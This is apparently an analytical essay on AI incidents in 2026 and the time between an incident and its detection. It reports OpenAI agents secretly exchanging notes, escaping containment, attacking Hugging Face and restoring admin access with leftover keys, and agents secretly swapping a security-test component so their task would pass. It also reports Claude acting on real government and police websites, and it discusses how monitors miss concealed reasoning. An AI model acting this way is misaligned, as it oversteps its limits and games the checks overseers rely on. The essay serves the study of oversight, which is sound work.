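| 25 July | – | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

Detection took nine days, measured from the attack, or about eight weeks, measured from the first forbidden internet access that a team saw. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. The staff who responded recognised that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network, but they let the test continue. After the second alert, the leaders responsible for such incidents still did not know about the notes or did not see why they mattered. A quicker alarm would have made little difference in June, because OpenAI already had the information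 and misjudged it. The company accepts that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. The third alert at OpenAI concerned only its internal systems. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI when they compared the login details the agents had used. Fortune (2026) concluded that OpenAI had apparently not known of the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the attack, and OpenAI might then have treated the episode as an internal problem.

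Within hours of understanding what had happened, OpenAI's staff closed the message channels and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July they thought they had shut down everything that used this family of models, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version that was still running.

### Incidents that took months to surface

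Other cases came to light much more slowly. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip did little harm, which is probably one reason it went unnoticed for so long. Unlike Hugging Face, which had to investigate a break-in, the police had no reason to find out who had sent it.

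*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case. Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them, and the public learned of them in October. The mistake recurred in August, so whatever allowed it in May was still there.

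An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics in June, and Australian authorities did not learn of it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents since July. The typical delay is probably longer than the known delays suggest, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet.

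Reporting laws did little to inform the public about the incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of them from AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, a White House task force told AI developers to report incidents immediately. Immediate reporting lets the government learn of an incident sooner after the company discovers it, but it cannot help while the company is unaware of the incident.

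### More work than people can read

Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the company's code. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much larger the problem could become. If a company ran 10,000 AI researchers that each produced 1,000 tokens a second, they would write almost 10<sup>12</sup> tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through 600 million words a week, or a little under 10<sup>8</sup> a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read.

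The thousand people in this example spend all their time reading, so they can't repeat an experiment or think about a surprising result. People don't need to read everything, just as the head of a laboratory doesn't read every researcher's notes, but the company would then have to rely on summaries. Each word of a summary would stand for about 10,000 tokens, which is like summarizing a 250-page book in about ten words.

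Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million within four years if computing power keeps doubling every seven months. With the slower growth in new chips that Epoch AI estimated in October, the ratio would rise about 40-fold instead of 100-fold. More efficient software would raise the ratio further.

A short summary can also be accurate but leave out what matters. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced the alert to a security test, but the people who could have acted did not find out the more important fact, that agents in separate tests had begun to share what they learned. Those people were dealing with one service and a few weeks of activity, far less than in Lermen's example.

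Reviewers also become less careful when a system is usually right. Lermen cites research on older kinds of automation in which people stopped double-checking after the first few results proved correct. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions a day, ten of which contain a serious violation. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand, staff receive about 1,009 alerts, and 1,000 of them are false. After a few weeks, someone who sees a strange alert from a security test will be inclined to assume it is harmless.

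### AI reviewers and their weak point

One reply is that AI systems can do the reviewing, and they improve along with the systems they review. OpenAI began to rely on this after the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that share stays constant, a company that runs a hundred times as many agents can monitor all of them with the same fraction of its computing power, which no team of human readers could do.

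OpenAI's account suggests that such monitoring might have prevented the attack. The company says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. But before July, it focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and left out some training and testing in which agents had tools. This suggests that OpenAI's failure in July was partly a failure to monitor widely enough, which is easier to correct than a lack of technology.

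The reply is weaker against a system that hides what it is doing. Lermen points out that AI reviewers must themselves be reliable and aligned, and that building such a reviewer is an unsolved problem in alignment research. A reviewer from the same model family as the agents may share their blind spots.

The written reasoning may also mislead reviewers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Pachocki said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Lermen reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, detectors of internal activity found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model had recognised that it was being tested, but the model mentioned this in only about 1%. A reviewer reading only the text would have missed nearly all these cases. Detectors are a partial remedy, because researchers have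 to know what to look for before they can build one.

### How a flaw could reach a successor

Discovering a fault late is more serious when the faulty system is helping to build the next one. If an agent gets a better score by breaking a rule and nobody notices, reinforcement learning makes the rule-breaking more likely. The resulting model may then write practice tasks for its successor, grade the successor's answers or review its code, and the flaw could spread through any of these jobs. Staff who later test the successor will look for faults they know about, so they may miss this one.

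Something like the first step may have happened at OpenAI. On 8 July, two or three days after OpenAI blocked the method its research agents had used to exchange notes, agents found a new one. They came from a model that OpenAI had trained while earlier agents were exchanging notes unnoticed. The model may have learned the habit in training, but OpenAI had also deliberately taught it to collaborate and persist, and agents with those skills might have thought of exchanging notes anyway. Researchers could test this by training a similar model without access to the notes and seeing whether it developed the same behaviour.

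On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. The second model could use the first one's work without anything being passed on through training, because that work was still in the shared system.

In another episode, agents secretly replaced a trusted component of a security test with their own version so that they could complete their task. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test used the altered component. If one had, the company might have judged a later model by a corrupted score. Overseers who rely on tests to approve each successor therefore have to protect those tests from the systems being tested.

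OpenAI contained the problem. It stopped work on the research model and on models derived from it, and locked away the saved versions. But a flaw becomes harder to repair when new generations arrive more quickly. The agents exchanged notes for 68 days before staff understood the connection with Hugging Face. If each model had helped produce a successor every month, there would have been two more generations by then. With a new generation every week, there would have been nine, and staff would have had to work out which of them had the flaw.

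### From alert to shutdown

OpenAI tightened its rules in August. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour, and it pages the safety, security and research teams for the most serious cases. If those teams can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. The new rule makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

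The rule soon applied to a real case. On 20 September, an agent in a training run without internet access found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

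Detection had improved from days to minutes in two months, though this was a simple violation of a kind OpenAI was now watching for. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Only the second assumption held. However, Kahn notes that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not respond to questions about this, so outsiders can't tell whether its monitoring caught everything that weekend.

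OpenAI has since described a central system, *Control Room*, that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop too. At Lermen's rate of 1,000 tokens a second, an agent would write about 35,000 more tokens in 35 seconds, compared with nine million in two and a half hours. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and nobody did in June. A complete list of running jobs would have helped in July, when one version of the research model kept running for days after staff believed they had shut everything down.

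### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies also stopped or delayed some of their work to improve their safeguards.

| Company | When | What it stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks from late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release |
| Anthropic | Announced around 1 September | Some training, and work on new product features |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models |
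| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next model |

Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's summer pause the first time the company had stopped parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the pause was not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack alone. It had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which committed the company to stopping. When training resumed, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and ran smaller ones to collect more evidence about how the models behaved.

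Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. About two weeks later, it paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic later suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had acted on real government websites.

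OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first and lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI decided to abandon the model involved in the September incident and train a new one from scratch. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was running all frontier training without live internet access and using its strongest models to search continually for weaknesses in the barriers.

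These pauses are good evidence that overseers inside a company can stop work even in a close race. OpenAI gave up time on its most valuable models twice in three months, and nobody outside the company forced it to. Each serious problem also led to better monitoring, and the second was caught far sooner than the first, which is a fair point against the idea that oversight will fail.

But all of this happened while AI was advancing at about twice its old pace, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is also roughly right for OpenAI. At that pace, AI progressed as much in the nine days before OpenAI recognised the attack as it used to in 18. At ten times the old pace, it would have made three months of progress. OpenAI can automate alerts and shutdowns, but staff still needed days to understand the July attack and weeks to rebuild the sandboxes. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon,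 which could shorten the repairs, though people would then have to trust AI to repair the barriers that contain it.

If progress were faster, a company that paused would also lose more ground to its rivals each day. Companies would therefore be more tempted to dismiss an ambiguous alert just when a mistake could do the most damage.

### How much time the delays buy

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such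 as alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay seems to have much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). While the training run is postponed, staff can still test ideas at small scale and improve existing models, and the run can use what they learn when it starts in January. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on further training anyway. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how the company used its chips.

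Amodei announced a second measure as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days, and compares the wait to "a control rod", the device Fermi used to keep his reactor's chain reaction slow.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new frontier model, but it is still modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the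 frontier*, considers a takeoff that requires six more generations of Claude. Even if all research stopped during every wait, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

The dispute is partly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that Anthropic's proposals would not gain that much time. Lifland thinks it needs many years, which would require an agreement with China because the US lead is far shorter. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss are one attempt at such a tool.

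A short wait could still be useful if it lasted long enough for staff to discover a dangerous flaw. Anthropic needed about two months to detect and report the false police tip, four times as long as its new waiting period. At OpenAI, a 60-day wait that started when agents began exchanging notes on 13 May would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face.
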